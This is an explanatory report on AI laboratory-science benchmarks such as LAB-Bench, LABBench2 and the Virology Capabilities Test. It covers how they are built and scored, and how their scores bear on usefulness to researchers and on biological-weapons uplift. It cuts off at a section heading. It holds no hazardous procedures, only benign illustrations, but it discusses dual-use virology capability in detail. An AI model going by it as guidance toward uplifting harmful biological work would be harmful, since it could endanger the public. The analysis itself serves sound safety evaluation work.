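# Laboratory-science benchmarks for AI: what their scores say about usefulness to researchers and about biological risk

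## What are laboratory-science benchmarks, and why are they read in two ways?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare AI models with each other and with people. Laboratory-science benchmarks test how well these systems handle the thinking that goes into experimental biology. The tasks include finding mistakes in written procedures, working out why an experiment failed, and drawing correct conclusions from papers and data. Most of the systems tested are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text, and often images, and can answer questions and carry out tasks in words or code. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, that benchmark designers often want the tasks to represent real-world use.

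Two of the best-known examples are LAB-Bench (2024), from the research organisation FutureHouse, and the Virology Capabilities Test (2025). People who want AI to speed up research cite high scores on such tests as a sign of progress, while people who worry about biological weapons cite them as a warning.

### Three kinds of task

A protocol is the written step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure, and troubleshooting means working out why an experiment failed and what to change. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, describes a way to test troubleshooting. A biologist takes a protocol, plants an error that would clearly ruin the result, then writes a question that describes the ruined result. In an invented example, a school class mixes baker's yeast with sugar and water to show that yeast gives off gas. The planted error is an instruction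 to use water straight from a boiling kettle, and no bubbles appear. The right answer is that the heat killed the yeast.

Practical virology questions are about laboratory work with viruses. Bryce Cai of SecureBio, an organisation that measures AI capabilities relevant to biosecurity, describes the format in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. The model receives a laboratory scenario and has to judge which factors matter. Suppose two students count the same sample of a virus that infects only bacteria, and one student's count is ten times the other's. The model has to select which of three options could explain the gap: a student misread the label on a diluted tube, forgot to correct for the dilution, or wrote the result in a different notebook. The first two could explain it, but the third could not. In a multiple-response question, an answer is correct only if it includes every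 correct option and no incorrect one, so selecting only the misread label would score zero.

To test reasoning over papers and data, a model might be shown a chart of the heights of bean plants grown under red, blue and white lamps over six weeks, and asked in which week the plants under red light first overtook those under blue. Laurent and colleagues make such questions harder by giving the model the whole paper instead of the chart, or by giving it neither, so that it has to find the paper itself.

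All three kinds of task are in silico, meaning the test-taker does them on paper or on a computer, with no physical experiment. Biologists contrast this with wet-lab work, where people handle real cells, chemicals and biological samples. A question about a failed wet-lab experiment is still an in silico task, because the test-taker can answer it without repeating the experiment.

Troubleshooting questions attract special interest because they come close to testing tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and rarely write down. Bengio and colleagues treat strong results on virology troubleshooting as a sign that models can supply some of this knowledge. The results can't show that models supply all of it, because written questions and answers can only cover know-how that somebody has put into words. They don't test steady hands or the ability to notice when a culture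 looks slightly wrong.

Reports of these tests usually compare the model's result with an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same questions under stated conditions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a baseline for which experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except LLMs and their colleagues. Most working scientists would ask a colleague. A model that "beats the experts" on such a test has outscored specialists working alone under a time limit, which is impressive but a narrower result than the phrase suggests.

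### One benchmark under two labels

FutureHouse announced LAB-Bench, a test of 2,457 questions in eight broad categories, on 16 July 2024. Rodriques (2024), in *LAB-Bench*, wrote that FutureHouse aimed to automate scientific research and that the test should help measure progress towards that goal. According to Rodriques, earlier science tests mostly measured knowledge, while LAB-Bench would measure whether a model can perform the tasks that research consists of.

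According to the announcement, matching human performance on all the categories was "necessary (but not sufficient)" for a system to be valuable as a scientific collaborator. Rodriques made a stronger claim about 41 multi-step questions on planning work with DNA, each of which would take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes. He said high accuracy on those was likely to be sufficient as well. But he conceded that the human evaluators had often found these questions too laborious to be worth their time, so the human score on them might be unreasonably low. The announcement does not discuss misuse.

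The same test also appeared in Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, created the library with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire presented it as a resource for safety research. In March 2026 the library's page for the test, Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench*, carried the heading "Safeguards".

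That placement is odd because LAB-Bench does not measure safeguards, which usually means the refusal training, filters and access limits that stop a model from giving dangerous help. A model scores well on LAB-Bench by answering questions correctly, and the scoring does not reward refusals.

In June 2026, the index of UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* still listed LAB-Bench under "Safeguards". The other benchmarks in that group help explain the heading. They include a set of 3,668 questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, and a test of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safety training. A second catalogue from the same month, UK AISI's *Evals*, lists LAB-Bench twice under "Science". One entry is tagged "Science, Biology, Safeguards". The other, for a different software version of the benchmark, is tagged "Science,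 Biology, Knowledge".

The "Safeguards" heading in the index is weak evidence about what LAB-Bench measures. The group also includes a test of stereotype bias and one about animal welfare, and the library accepts contributions from outside the institute, so the heading is not an official finding that LAB-Bench measures danger. Still, a library for safety research includes a test that FutureHouse wrote to track progress towards automated science, and whoever filed it evidently had trouble deciding whether it was for safety research or for tracking that progress.

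Biologists call knowledge or equipment dual use if people can use it for both beneficial and harmful ends. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes that a system that can identify a harmful biological mechanism may also be able to identify a therapy. Cai, a specialist in the field, called the rise in biology scores both "a pretty exciting time for science" and a double-edged sword.

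A second reason for the overlap is that researchers are restricted in what they can test. A study of whether AI helps people make weapons could break national security law or international treaties, and its results could be dangerous to publish. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers therefore often rely on benign proxy tasks, which are similar but harmless procedures such as growing low-risk bacteria. So safety evaluators often have to measure how much AI helps with ordinary lab work, which is also what developers of research assistants want to measure.

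### What each reading claims

In the usefulness reading, a high score is evidence that a trained scientist works better with the model than without it, for example by avoiding failed experiments or finding out sooner why they failed. A model can be useful even if it helps with only part of the work. If it reads figures well but does everything else poorly, a scientist can still use it for figures.

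On the hazard reading, a high score is evidence that someone could do harmful work with a model's help that they could not otherwise do. Bengio and colleagues describe how a model might reduce the expertise needed by gathering scattered technical information, explaining it and fitting it to the user's problem. They also report sceptical experts' objection that a novice would still have to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures by hand. The hazard claim is harder to establish than the usefulness claim, because help with one step does little for a person who cannot manage the next, and some steps are physical.

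The two claims also usually concern different people. The usefulness claim is about people with years of training. Discussions of hazard tend to focus on novices, though experts have not settled whether AI would mainly enable novices or make people with existing expertise more efficient. A model could help one group a great deal and the other hardly at all.

For all their differences, both claims have the same form. Each compares a person who has the model with the same person who does not. The name for the difference is uplift: how much better a person does with the model than with the other resources they would have had, usually the internet. In symbols,

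uplift = (performance with the model) − (performance with the other resources alone).

Writers do not use the word "uplift" consistently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK institute ties it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next, which does not involve human performance. The word also implies a gain, although the measured difference can be zero or negative. To interpret a claim that a model "provides uplift", a reader needs to know who was doing the task and what they used when they did not have the model.

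### Testing a model and testing a person

A benchmark measures how a model performs alone on a fixed set of questions, so it supplies neither term of that subtraction. To measure uplift directly, researchers run a trial in which they randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare how the two groups do. They need random assignment because the same person can't attempt a problem for the first time both with and without AI.

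The same benchmark score can correspond to very different gains for the people who use the model. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 troubleshooting questions correctly. A novice who could answer only 5 unaided, and who copies the model every time, would score 70, a gain of 65. A specialist who could already answer 65 would gain at most 5 if the model also gets all of those right. If the specialist and the model miss entirely different questions, the specialist could gain up to 35, because between them they can answer all 100. The gain depends on how much the person already knew and whether the model can answer questions the person can't.

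The gains for the specialist are also upper limits, because reaching them requires accepting the model's answer when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. People often lack the judgement to do this. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices who could use several leading models scored 0.422 on LAB-Bench questions, while a model working alone scored 0.605. Using the model's score to estimate the novices' would have overstated their performance by more than 40%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test that covers many academic subjects, the same approach would have understated it, because the novices with models outscored every model working alone.

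Benchmarks are still useful for questions about people, partly because they are cheap and quick, unlike trials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a 2026 trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked over eight weeks. The researchers used biology benchmark scores to choose which models to offer, then used the trial to find out how those models affected people's work at the bench. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to describe the fact that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

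Wrong answers widen that gap. The simplest scoring rule, the share of questions answered correctly, gives no credit for either a confident mistake or an "I don't know", but their consequences in a laboratory are very different. A researcher who gets an "I don't know" looks elsewhere, while one who follows bad advice may lose a week and a batch of samples, and could finish behind a colleague who had only the internet. Leading models still give confident but incorrect answers at significant rates, and users tend to trust answers that sound confident. Such an error simply sets a scientist back, but if the user is attempting harm, it might stop the project or cause an accident.

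Anyone who uses a benchmark score as evidence of either usefulness to researchers or biological risk therefore needs to know what can be inferred from the score about the people who will use the model, and what happens to those people when the model's advice is wrong.

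## What do the general laboratory tests measure, and how do models score?

LAB-Bench is now mainly of historical interest, but its design explains why the first scores were low, why later ones rose quickly and why its makers replaced it. Three of its eight categories tested finding facts in papers, supplementary files and databases. The other five were reading figures, reading tables, working with DNA and protein sequences, troubleshooting protocols, and planning work with DNA. Every question was multiple choice because, according to Rodriques, in 2024 FutureHouse did not trust models to grade free-text answers in most of the categories.

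When LAB-Bench was released in July 2024, people outscored the available models by a wide margin on almost everything. The exception was reading tables, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowly beat people, counting only the questions it chose to answer. On figures, most models did about as well as guessing. The comparison favored people, though, because they could use any tool except AI chatbots, while the models had no tools. Rodriques expected models with the right tools to do much better in several categories, perhaps as well as people. By 2026, according to Laurent and colleagues, models had outscored people on some parts of LAB-Bench and were near saturation on others, meaning that their scores were almost too high for the test to tell them apart.

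Rodriques also noted that a model taking a multiple-choice test can rule out unlikely options and guess among the rest. On the DNA-planning questions, some models beat chance by skipping the hard questions and guessing at the easier ones, even though they could not work out any of the answers. He advised checking multiple-choice results by having people grade free-text answers to the same questions.

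### What LABBench2 contains

Laurent and colleagues announced LABBench2 in February 2026 for Edison Scientific, a company that wants to automate scientific discovery. The benchmark had 1,892 tasks then and has 1,912 in their May 2026 paper. They dropped multiple choice, so the model now answers most tasks in free text, and a second model compares its answer with the key. When many answers could be right, as in designing a piece of DNA, a program checks whether the design would work.

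The table gives the best score in each task family on the leaderboard that Laurent and colleagues maintain. The leaderboard was last updated in March 2026, according to *Edison Advances*, Edison Scientific's index of its benchmarks, so the scores belong to models from around the start of 2026.

| Task family | What the model has to do | Tasks | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LitQA3 | Find a research paper and answer from its full text | 168 | 85.1% |
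| PatentQA | Find a patent and answer from it | 121 | 90.9% |
| TrialQA | Find a clinical trial and answer from its record | 120 | 93.3% |
| SourceQuality | Explain why experts left a study out of a review | 150 | 90.0% |
| SuppQA2 | Answer from a paper's supplementary files | 125 | 36.8% |
| FigQA2 | Read a figure from the image | 101 | 66.3% |
| | Read it from the whole paper | 101 | 64.4% |
| | Find the paper, then read it | 101 | 42.6% |
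| TableQA2 | Read a table from the image | 100 | 95.0% |
| | Read it from the whole paper | 100 | 88.0% |
| | Find the paper, then read it | 100 | 70.0% |
| DbQA2 | Find a record in a specialised database | 86 | 45.3% |
| ProtocolQA2 | Name the error in a protocol | 125 | 61.6% |
| SeqQA2 | Work with DNA and protein sequences | 400 | 44.2% |
| CloningQA | Plan a piece of work with DNA from start to finish | 14 | 35.7% |

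About two-thirds of the LABBench2 tasks (1,287) involve finding or reading documents, and only 125 (7%) involve troubleshooting a protocol. The overall score therefore mainly measures reading and is poor evidence of how much a model can help at the bench. The ProtocolQA2 score is more relevant to that question.

### Naming the error in a protocol

Contracted experts write the ProtocolQA2 items from real protocols. Some protocols come from public collections and others from the experts' own laboratories. A few of the laboratory protocols are unpublished, so a model is unlikely to have seen them in training. The expert plants an error in the protocol, such as the boiling water in the yeast example, and the model has to identify it. Laurent and colleagues chose longer and more complex protocols than those in LAB-Bench, and in some items the model has to find the error in a PDF.

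For example, a question could start from a school method for separating the dyes in black felt-tip ink. The pupil draws a pencil line 2 cm from the bottom of a strip of filter paper, puts a dot of ink on the line and stands the strip in 1 cm of water. As the water rises through the paper, it carries the dyes up at different speeds and leaves bands of colour. The question writer changes 1 cm of water to 3 cm and adds that the strip came out nearly blank and the water turned grey. The right answer is that the water covered the dot, so the ink dissolved into the water instead of moving up the paper.

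In a multiple-choice version, the options might be that the water was too deep, the pencil line was too faint, the jar was too tall or the pupil used too little ink. Someone who has never seen the experiment could get this right, because only deep water explains where the ink went. In the open-response version, the model has to find the one wrong number in a page of instructions and connect it to the grey jar without a list of options.

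Laurent and colleagues also tell the model to return a single error, because models tend to suggest several changes at once. Without that rule, a model could list six possible errors and get credit for including the right one. A scientist would still have to work out which of the six to fix.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the format can matter. Suppose a model can truly work out a share *k* of the answers and guesses at the rest, with *m* options still in play after it has struck out the implausible ones. Its expected score is

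score = *k* + (1 − *k*) / *m*.

On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a model that can answer half the questions and guesses at random on the rest would score about 62.5%. If it could narrow each of the remaining questions to two options, it would score about 75%. It would score about 50% if the same questions were open response.

Results from Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, support the same conclusion. Meta tested four models on two sets of questions about practical laboratory knowledge. On 200 questions with one correct option, the models scored between 69.5% and 76.5%. On 100 multiple-response questions, where a model had to select exactly the right options, they scored between 28.7% and 42.2%. Each model scored at least 31 points lower on the second set. The two sets contained different questions, so part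 of the gap may come from their content, but the lower chance of guessing correctly is also a likely cause. With four statements there are 15 ways to select at least one, so a blind guess has a 1 in 15 chance of being right, compared with 1 in 4 when only one option is correct.

Multiple-choice tests can also have bad answer keys. In *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026), a test of bioengineering from 22 research groups, models scored up to 90% on multiple-choice questions. Experts then re-examined 40 of the 380 questions, chosen because models did especially well or badly on them, and flagged 21 for revision or removal. The other 340 are probably better, since the 40 were the most likely to be faulty, but all the questions had already been approved by the people who wrote them and by a central quality check.

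The original ProtocolQA was multiple choice, with 82 questions in the version Meta used. OpenAI wrote its own open-response versions, and ProtocolQA2 made open response the standard format. On Edison Scientific's *ProtocolQA2* leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro is first with 61.6%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 58.4%, while GPT-5.2 scored 41.6%. All three used tools. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) reports a score of 63.2% for ProtoPilot, an agent built for protocol work, and 62.0% for Gemini 3 Pro with tools.

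That lead of 1.2 points is too small to mean anything, because with only 125 questions, chance alone can move a score near 60% by eight or nine points in either direction. Scores also depend on how a run is set up. Edison Scientific lists two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 without tools, 48.4% from a January run marked as a retry and 32.8% from a March run. A model's approximate score is more dependable. The Inspect Evals library published a June 2026 rerun of Laurent and colleagues' test, graded by a Claude model, in which GPT-5.2 scored 44.7%, close to its earlier 41.6%.

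A model that identifies the right error six times in ten could save a working scientist many repeat experiments. The real rate would probably be lower, because every test protocol contains an error and the model is told so. In a laboratory, the written protocol may be correct and the failure may come from an old reagent or a handling mistake. This family of questions matters more for assessing biological risk than any other in LABBench2, because a novice working alone has no supervisor to ask why something failed. But the question writer describes the failure clearly and accurately, which a novice would have to do without help.

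### Ignoring changes that do no harm

In Igor Ivanov's BioLP-bench (2024), as Meta describe it, a model has to find the mistake that would make an experiment fail and ignore harmless changes to the same protocol. The harmless changes make it harder to do well simply by remembering the usual protocol and spotting whatever differs. The protocols cover 11 common laboratory techniques. The model answers in free text, and another model grades the answer.

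In the ink experiment, the question writer might also replace the glass jar with a plastic one and change a ten-minute wait to twelve minutes. All three details differ from the textbook, but only the depth of the water matters. To answer correctly, the model needs some understanding of why each step is there.

The four models in Meta's report scored between 12.5% and 25.0%. All four are open-weight models (anyone can download them) from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. The kind of mistake still matters for any model, because an experienced scientist can immediately dismiss a false alarm about a plastic jar, but a beginner can't and may change a step that was working.

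### Changing a protocol for a new purpose

Scientists often need to adapt a working published protocol to a different sample or machine. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests this using records from Benchling, a software platform where laboratories keep their protocols. Its 149 tasks, from 96 protocols, are based on the differences between published protocols and the versions that scientists used. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real requests that scientists made to AI agents, contrasts tasks that come from practice with most benchmark tasks, which experts invent. UK AISI also says that automated evaluations need to resemble real use.

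At least two scientists with doctorates and three years of laboratory work reviewed each task. The model receives the published protocol and a question worded as a scientist might ask it, and it can search the internet. A grading model checks the answer against a list of items that a good answer should contain, scoring each item 0, 1 or 2. Important items carry more weight.

Suppose a teacher runs the ink experiment with permanent markers and switches from water to rubbing alcohol because water does not dissolve the ink. The list might include covering the jar because alcohol evaporates (weight 3), keeping it away from flames (weight 2) and writing the change on the class worksheet (weight 1). An answer that fully addresses covering the jar and updating the worksheet but omits the flames earns 6 + 0 + 2 = 8 of 12 available points, or 67%. An answer can therefore get a respectable score while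 omitting a precaution that a careful person would always include.

Claude Opus 5 scored highest of nine models, earning 59.2% of the available credit, while the others earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. The shares of fully satisfactory answers would be lower. On *LifeSciBench*, another 2026 test that uses lists of this kind, the best model, GPT-Rosalind, earned 57.6% of the credit but passed only 36.1% of the tasks.

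Sivakumar and colleagues also ran each task ten times. Claude Opus 5 would score 75.3% if someone always picked the best of its ten answers, which is an upper limit because no one judges perfectly. An experienced scientist who reads several answers might get partway to that score, while a novice would have more trouble telling good answers from ones that only sound plausible. This is one reason to expect the same model to be more useful to a specialist than to a novice on this kind of work.

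The models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence. They did worse at troubleshooting and adaptation, where the answer depends on which explanation is most likely or which approach is best. Sivakumar and colleagues attribute the weaker results to missing tacit knowledge. This is plausible, but it is based on an informal reading of the failures.

The percentages depend on the grader. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the nine models tested, graded all the answers. When Sivakumar and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 regrade 20 of the tasks, Claude Opus 5's own score rose from 55.0% to 65.6%. The other models' scores rose less, and Claude Opus 5 came first under both graders. The order of the models is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages. Refusals also affect the scores, because they count as zero. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which came last, refused 7.1% of the attempts,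 so part of its low score reflects caution about biology questions rather than a lack of laboratory skill.

The 59.2% can't be compared with a human score, because nobody measured how many points a specialist would earn. The reviewers checked only that a specialist could answer each question. Sivakumar and colleagues picked difficult tasks and allowed no follow-up questions, so models may do better on the routine adjustments that take up most days in the laboratory.

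### Finding and reading the literature

To answer a LitQA3 question, the model has to find one particular research paper and read its full text. An invented example is a question about which colour of sugar-water bowl drew the most bees on rainy days in a meadow experiment. Many pages discuss bees and colour, but only one paper has the rainy-day counts. Question writers have to make sure that no other source gives or contradicts the answer.

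The older version, LitQA2, was also multiple-choice, so a model that had read in many places that bees like blue could have picked blue without looking for the paper. Laurent and colleagues reworded some of the old questions to remove the options and wrote most of the others from scratch. GPT-5.2 Pro still reached 85.1%. By early 2026, the best models could usually find a specific fact in the main text of a published paper.

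Search tools account for much of this success. In Meta's tests of LitQA2, models that had scored below human experts scored above them once they could search a library of papers. Meta had put every paper the questions came from in that library, which made the search far easier than searching the whole web. LitQA3 doesn't provide such a library, so its scores are better evidence of what a model can find for a user.

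The figure and table tasks each come in three versions, which test finding separately from reading. The model gets an image of the figure or table, gets the whole paper, or has to find the paper first. For figures, the best scores on Laurent and colleagues' leaderboard are 66.3% from the image, 64.4% from the whole paper and 42.6% when the model has to find the paper. Using the whole paper instead of the image lowers the best score by only about 2 points, while having to find the paper lowers it by more than 20. Table scores are higher but follow a similar pattern, with 95.0% from the image and 70.0% when the model has to find the paper.

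The LitQA3 scores suggest that models can find papers. Laurent and colleagues think the trouble is getting at the contents, since a model may reach the right paper and still fail to open or read the part that holds the answer. The clearest case is supplementary files, the extra documents that accompany a paper, where the best score is 36.8%. Laurent and colleagues tentatively blame the mixture of PDFs, spreadsheets and other formats. This weakness limits how much models can help with both legitimate research and harmful work, because supplementary files often contain detailed methods that the main text leaves out and that people need to repeat an experiment.

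Models have similar difficulty with database questions. GPT-5.2 got 7.0% of them right without tools, and the best model with tools got only 45.3%. The model has to choose the right database, work out how its records are organised and tell apart entries with nearly the same name.

Laurent and colleagues built SourceQuality, a test of judgement, from 100 published systematic reviews, in which experts collect all the studies on a medical question and record why they left some out. The model reads the research question and the identifier of a rejected study, and has to explain the rejection. A model that does this well could help both scientists and people with harmful aims avoid losing time on unreliable studies. Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.0%, but the reviews are public, so a model that can search the web might find the experts' reasons and repeat them.

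Web search may therefore turn a test of judgement back into a test of finding information. To address this, Princeton University's *SciConBench* blocks the model from looking up the published answer, adds questions as new research comes out, and scores the conclusions the model reaches from the evidence.

The difference between finding a fact and reaching a conclusion matters a great deal for uplift. A person with a search engine can usually find a published fact in an afternoon without AI. A model saves a scientist that time, which is a real benefit when there are fifty facts to find. But a high LitQA3 score adds little evidence of biological risk, because uplift is measured against what a person can already do with the internet.

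LABBench2 hardly tests whether a model can combine facts from different papers, because its question writers had to make each answer depend on a single source, which makes grading reliable. A model could score 100% on LitQA3 and still be poor at combining facts, or the reverse. Combining a result from one paper with a method from another and a warning from a third may lead to a conclusion that no search would have returned. This can help a scientist find an explanation nobody has written down, but it is also the kind of help that worries safety evaluators.

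### How much tools help

Models score much higher on average when they can search and run code. On Laurent and colleagues' leaderboard, GPT-5.2 rises from a mean of 34.5% without tools to 60.9% with them, Gemini 3 Pro from 40.4% to 56.4%, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 32.5% to 47.1%. The comparison is slightly inexact because the runs with tools cover 14 of the 15 sets of tasks, while some of the runs without tools cover all 15. GPT-5.2 ranks fourth of the five models without tools and first with them, so scores without tools could mislead someone choosing a model to use with them.

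Tools raise scores much less on protocol questions. On ProtocolQA2, Gemini 3 Pro gains 8 points, GPT-5.2 about 6 and Claude Opus 4.6 about 5. This makes sense, because the model is already given the protocol, and the experiments are invented, so no web page explains what went wrong in them.

Finding errors in protocols without search is better evidence of uplift than finding patents with search, even though the patent score is higher. Uplift means that a person would do something with the model that they could not otherwise do. Search raises the patent score, and users could have done part of that work themselves with the same search engine, but they could not have found the error in a protocol by typing the question into a search box.

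### Why scores fell, and what happened next

When Laurent and colleagues ran the same models on both tests, every model scored lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench in every task family the tests share. The drops ranged from 26 to 46 percentage points, depending on the model and the task family. In molecular biology, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7% on LAB-Bench's sequence questions in the tests that accompanied ProtoPilot, and it leads Edison's leaderboard on LABBench2's sequence questions with 44.2%.

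The models scored lower on the second test because the test had changed, not because they were worse at biology. Laurent and colleagues removed the answer options, made models find material that LAB-Bench had given them, and wrote many new questions. They also wanted the test to be harder, so some of the drop was intended and does not by itself prove that the old scores were inflated.

Having to find the paper can by itself lower scores by about 25 points, as the figure and table tasks show. Removing the answer options could lower them by about as much, judging by the arithmetic above and Meta's results. Either change could roughly account for the smallest drops, and both together for the largest. The earlier high scores therefore accurately measured an easier job than the one facing a novice or a scientist with a failed experiment, because someone had already found the right page and narrowed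 the answer to a few possibilities.

LABBench2 scores soon rose. In March 2026 the best mean on Edison's leaderboard was 60.9%. In August, Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), listed scores of 82.1% for the new model, 81.2% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 80.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 76.1% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Models had clearly improved, but the gap between 60.9% and 82.1% may overstate the improvement. Google DeepMind reports only one overall figure for each model, and that figure depends heavily on which versions of the questions are used. A model that reads tables from images can score 25 points higher than one that has to find the papers. The questions have also been public since February, and the model card gives March 2026 as the limit of the model's knowledge in some fields, so a few answers may have been in its training data. FutureHouse had kept a fifth of the LAB-Bench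 questions private to detect this kind of leak.

Two of the models on Google DeepMind's list also took BenchBench-Protocol. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 81.2% on LABBench2 but earned 45.3% of the credit on BenchBench-Protocol. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 76.1% and 34.1%, and its refusals explain only two or three points of the difference. The scores aren't directly comparable, because LABBench2 counts correct answers and BenchBench-Protocol counts points on a list. But the BenchBench-Protocol scores are more relevant to a laboratory that wants help adapting its protocols, because they come from changes that scientists really made. They probably understate how well the models handle everyday adjustments, since Sivakumar and colleagues chose the hard cases.

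## What does the Virology Capabilities Test show?

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is mostly troubleshooting, all of it in virology, whereas only 7% of the tasks in LABBench2 involve troubleshooting. SecureBio released the VCT in April 2025 with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, and it soon became a common reference in debates about AI and biological weapons. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that the test came up throughout a US congressional hearing on AI and biosecurity.

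### How SecureBio built the test

Sixty-eight virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratories, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Each virologist had at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was just under six. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions, and neither the writers nor the reviewers knew who the others were. People without the expertise then tried to answer the questions using web search, and SecureBio removed the ones they could answer. Of the 322 questions that remained, 221 include an image, because virologists often have to judge a result by eye.

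The web-search check makes the test more relevant to uplift because it removes questions that people could answer without a model. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a 2025 review of developers' safety tests, rates VCT as substantially more informative about biological risk than LAB-Bench. One reason is that LAB-Bench's troubleshooting questions use public protocols with errors added, and someone planning harm could look up the correct versions.

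VCT covers virology methods with dual-use potential and others closely related to them. SecureBio left out general methods of molecular and cell biology, which a beginner would need first, and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

For the expert baseline, virologists answered questions in their declared specialties. They could use the internet and did not get questions they had written or reviewed.

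### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists when SecureBio compared them on the same questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already beaten the median virologist, so models had been ahead for more than a year before anyone published the comparison.

Scores have kept rising. The 2026 results in the table come from SecureBio's assessments of OpenAI models before their release.

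| Test-taker | Result published | VCT score | Virologists outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists, on their own specialties | 2025 | 22.1% (average) | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 2025 | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 52.0% | All |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | About 54% | All |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | About 61% | Not stated |

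According to SecureBio, GPT-5.5 was the second model to outscore every virologist who took the test, after Gemini 3.1 Pro. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) puts that model about three points above GPT-6 Astra and gives the expert baseline as 21.6%. The 61% score comes from a version with its biological filters switched off, and it excludes questions the model refused. It measures what the model knows, and someone using the public version might get much less help.

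Models that anyone can download are not far behind. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 of them on the 107 text-only questions in VCT-v2, an updated version of the test. GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4% and Reflection AI's own model, Beam, scored 52%, while experts scored 21.1%. The gap between GLM-5.2 and Beam is about five questions, so their order means little. GLM-5.2's score is also not directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 61%, because Reflection AI left out the questions with images and counted refusals as wrong answers.

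### Why experts score so low

Virologists scored only 22% on questions in their own specialties largely because of how VCT is scored, so the result doesn't necessarily mean they give bad advice. VCT uses multiple-response questions, with four to ten statements each in VCT-v2, and an answer with even one wrong judgement gets no credit.

As an illustration, suppose a loaf of bread has failed to rise, and the question is which of five facts could explain it:

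- The yeast was three years old.
- The baker poured boiling milk onto the yeast.
- The dough had ten minutes to rise in a cold room.
- The baking tin was made of glass.
- The baker used brown sugar instead of white.

The first three could explain the flat loaf. A baker who picks those three and the brown sugar scores zero, despite judging four of the five facts correctly. So does someone who has never baked and picks only the glass tin.

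If a test-taker judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting a question with *n* statements right is

score = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

With five statements, 74% accuracy per statement gives a score of about 22%, close to the average virologist's, and 85% accuracy gives about 44%, close to o3's. In this illustration, o3 scores twice as high as the average virologist because it gets 11 more statements right out of every 100. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 61% would correspond to about 91% accuracy per statement.

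The same difference in accuracy per statement produces a larger ratio between scores when questions contain more statements. With four statements, accuracies of 74% and 85% give scores of 30% and 52%. With ten, they give 5% and 20%, so the higher score is four times the lower one.

Judgements about the five statements are not independent, since a baker who understands yeast will probably get them all right. At the opposite extreme from independence, a test-taker either knows the whole answer or tosses a coin for each statement. Scores of 22% and 44% would then correspond to about 60% and 71% accuracy per statement. Both figures are lower than if the judgements were independent, but the gap is still about 11 points.

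A gap of that size can still matter, since the share of wrong judgements falls from 26% to 15% in the first version of the illustration. Whether the doubled score is a fair summary depends on the experiment. A partly correct answer earns no credit on VCT, but it may help a great deal if the scientist can change one thing, look at the result and try again. It may be much less useful to a scientist who has only one sample and must get everything right at once.

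The format can also hide progress. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares results from an early version of VCT, in which models had to pick a single answer, with results from the recommended format, in which they had to select all the correct ones. Both o1 and the newer o3 scored 59% on the early version, but on the recommended format o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may be saturated, though a ceiling as low as 59% would be strange unless many of the questions had no single best option.

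Model and expert scores are therefore comparable only if both took the same kind of test. Comparing a model's 59% on the single-answer version with the virologists' 22% would greatly exaggerate the model's lead. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives an average human score of 40% on another set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. So "the expert baseline in virology" can mean 22% or 40%, depending on which questions the experts answered and how.

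The choice of questions also lowers the scores. Many come from unusual problems that one virologist happened to encounter, and the web-search check removed the easier ones. A competent virologist may have used a method for years without seeing it fail in the way a question describes.

### Are models reproducing a consensus?

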